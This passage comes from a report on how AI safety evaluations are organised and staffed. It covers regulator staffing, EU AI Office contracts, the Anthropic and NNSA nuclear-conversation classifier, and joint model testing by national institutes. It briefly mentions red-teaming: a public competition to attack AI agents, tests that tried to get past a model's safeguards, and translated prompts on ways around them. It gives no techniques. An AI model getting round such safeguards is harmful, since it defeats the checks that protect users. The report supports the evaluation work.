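Stein and colleagues think a public body's staff should grow with the size of the industry, its level of risk and its concentration in a few companies. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of people, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. This estimate is based on a comparison with other regulators, not on a count of the tests that AI needs, so it gives only an order of magnitude. It is still plausible, because the UK's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff without supervising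 a private market of auditors, which would require people to license firms, repeat some of their work and handle disputes.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes four ways to develop tests. A government can develop a test itself, work with a contractor, give a grant to an outside group or leave the job to AI companies. The proposal lists nine criteria for choosing among these options and applies the criteria in two steps. The government first identifies who is capable of developing the test, then decides who among them is suitable, for instance because they have no serious conflict of interest.

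The order of the steps matters when testing whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. A university group might be very independent but lack the secret knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one, so the first step would exclude it. Many organisations would pass the first step for a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users, and the choice among them would depend mainly on their independence and cost.

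Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a program that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic built the program and generated artificial conversations to test it. In early tests, the program classified 96% of conversations correctly. Dividing the work this way let each side keep most of its secrets, but the result is not an independent assessment because Anthropic was building a safeguard for its own product.

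The European Union's AI Office has more legal power than any invited evaluator. The AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, including members of a scientific panel of up to 60 people.

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, split into six parts. Five each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. METR is among the organisations that give the office technical help.

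An equal split would give each part about €1.5 million. At an illustrative €200,000 a year per specialist, that would pay for seven or eight person-years. The office can therefore get a small team in each subject without hiring permanent staff, and can choose a different contractor next time if the work is poor. The contracts also give smaller organisations income that does not come from AI companies.

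But the office still needs its own experts to write the contracts and judge the results. If it had only one official for each of the five risks, a single resignation could leave it unable to tell whether a contractor had done good work. Two officials for each risk would make ten people, far fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues suggest, but they would have little time for anything except supervising contractors.

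Contractors can also have ties to developers, such as METR's free use of companies' models. A government that buys expertise from the same few organisations that developers invite may get fewer independent opinions than it has contracts. It could partly address this by hiring a contractor that has never worked with the developer being evaluated, if it can find one with the necessary skill.

The two kinds of organisation can work together without a formal contract for every task. The UK institute supported the large public competition to attack AI agents, which Gray Swan, a private company, ran on its platform. This gave the institute access to far more people than it employs, and it did not have to recruit or manage them.

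### Joint tests by national institutes

Even a large national institute lacks some skills. For example, it is unlikely to have staff who can judge a model's answers in Telugu, Kiswahili and Korean. Institutes can share specialists by testing the same model together, but only if their results are comparable.

The American and British institutes published their first joint assessment in November 2024. They tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. It was the American institute's first published assessment, so the newer team could work alongside an established one. The model is now very old, and its scores can't be used to judge current systems.

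The exercise was designed to assess a model, not to compare two teams. The institutes pooled different tests and expertise, so their assessment was broader than either could easily have produced alone. Measuring how much two teams differ would require them to run at least some of the same tests separately and compare the results.

An international network of institutes has run three joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean staff led the first, in November 2024. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. Its main purpose was to learn how institutes could test a model together.

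Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. Teams from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK tested two openly available models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and ways around a model's safeguards. Both people and an AI model judged the answers.

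The results varied by language and type of harm, but so did the AI judge's reliability when the teams compared it with human judges. Inconsistent judging could therefore explain part of the apparent difference between languages, as with the two equally unsafe systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. The participants concluded that they needed translations that made sense in each culture, more careful testing of the AI judge's instructions and clearer guidelines for the human judges.

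The teams could check for this by all judging the same few hundred answers in a language they share. If one team rated twice as many dangerous as another did, they would know to adjust their results or rewrite the guidelines. This would take little work compared with the rest of the exercise.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking. Because testing agents was still new, the participants focused on problems of method instead of the models' scores. An agent's result can depend on the tools it has, how many steps it can take and how many times it can try. Two institutes that set these differently could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent without either making a mistake.

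Joint testing needs few people in each country. If two models each answer 6,000 prompts and a person takes two minutes to judge each answer (an illustrative figure), judging all 12,000 answers takes 400 hours, or 50 working days. Nine teams sharing the work would each spend less than six days on it. Translation, planning and writing the report would add to this, but a small institute could still contribute usefully with two or three people.

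Coordination is harder because nine teams form 36 pairs, and each team has its own government, legal rules and timetable. Putting one institute in charge reduces the necessary links to eight, which is probably one reason each exercise had leaders. An institute can also drop out when its government's priorities change. The American institute helped lead the first exercise but is not among the named participants in the other two.

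The network's exercises also used mostly public models and tests, which avoided the hardest problem, getting access to unreleased models. A developer that hesitates to give one institute an unreleased model will be even more reluctant to give it to nine. The institutes could still compare their methods on a public model and then let one or two of them test the unreleased one. They would gain most of the benefit of shared practice, but the final result would depend on a small team whose work the other institutes could not repeat.
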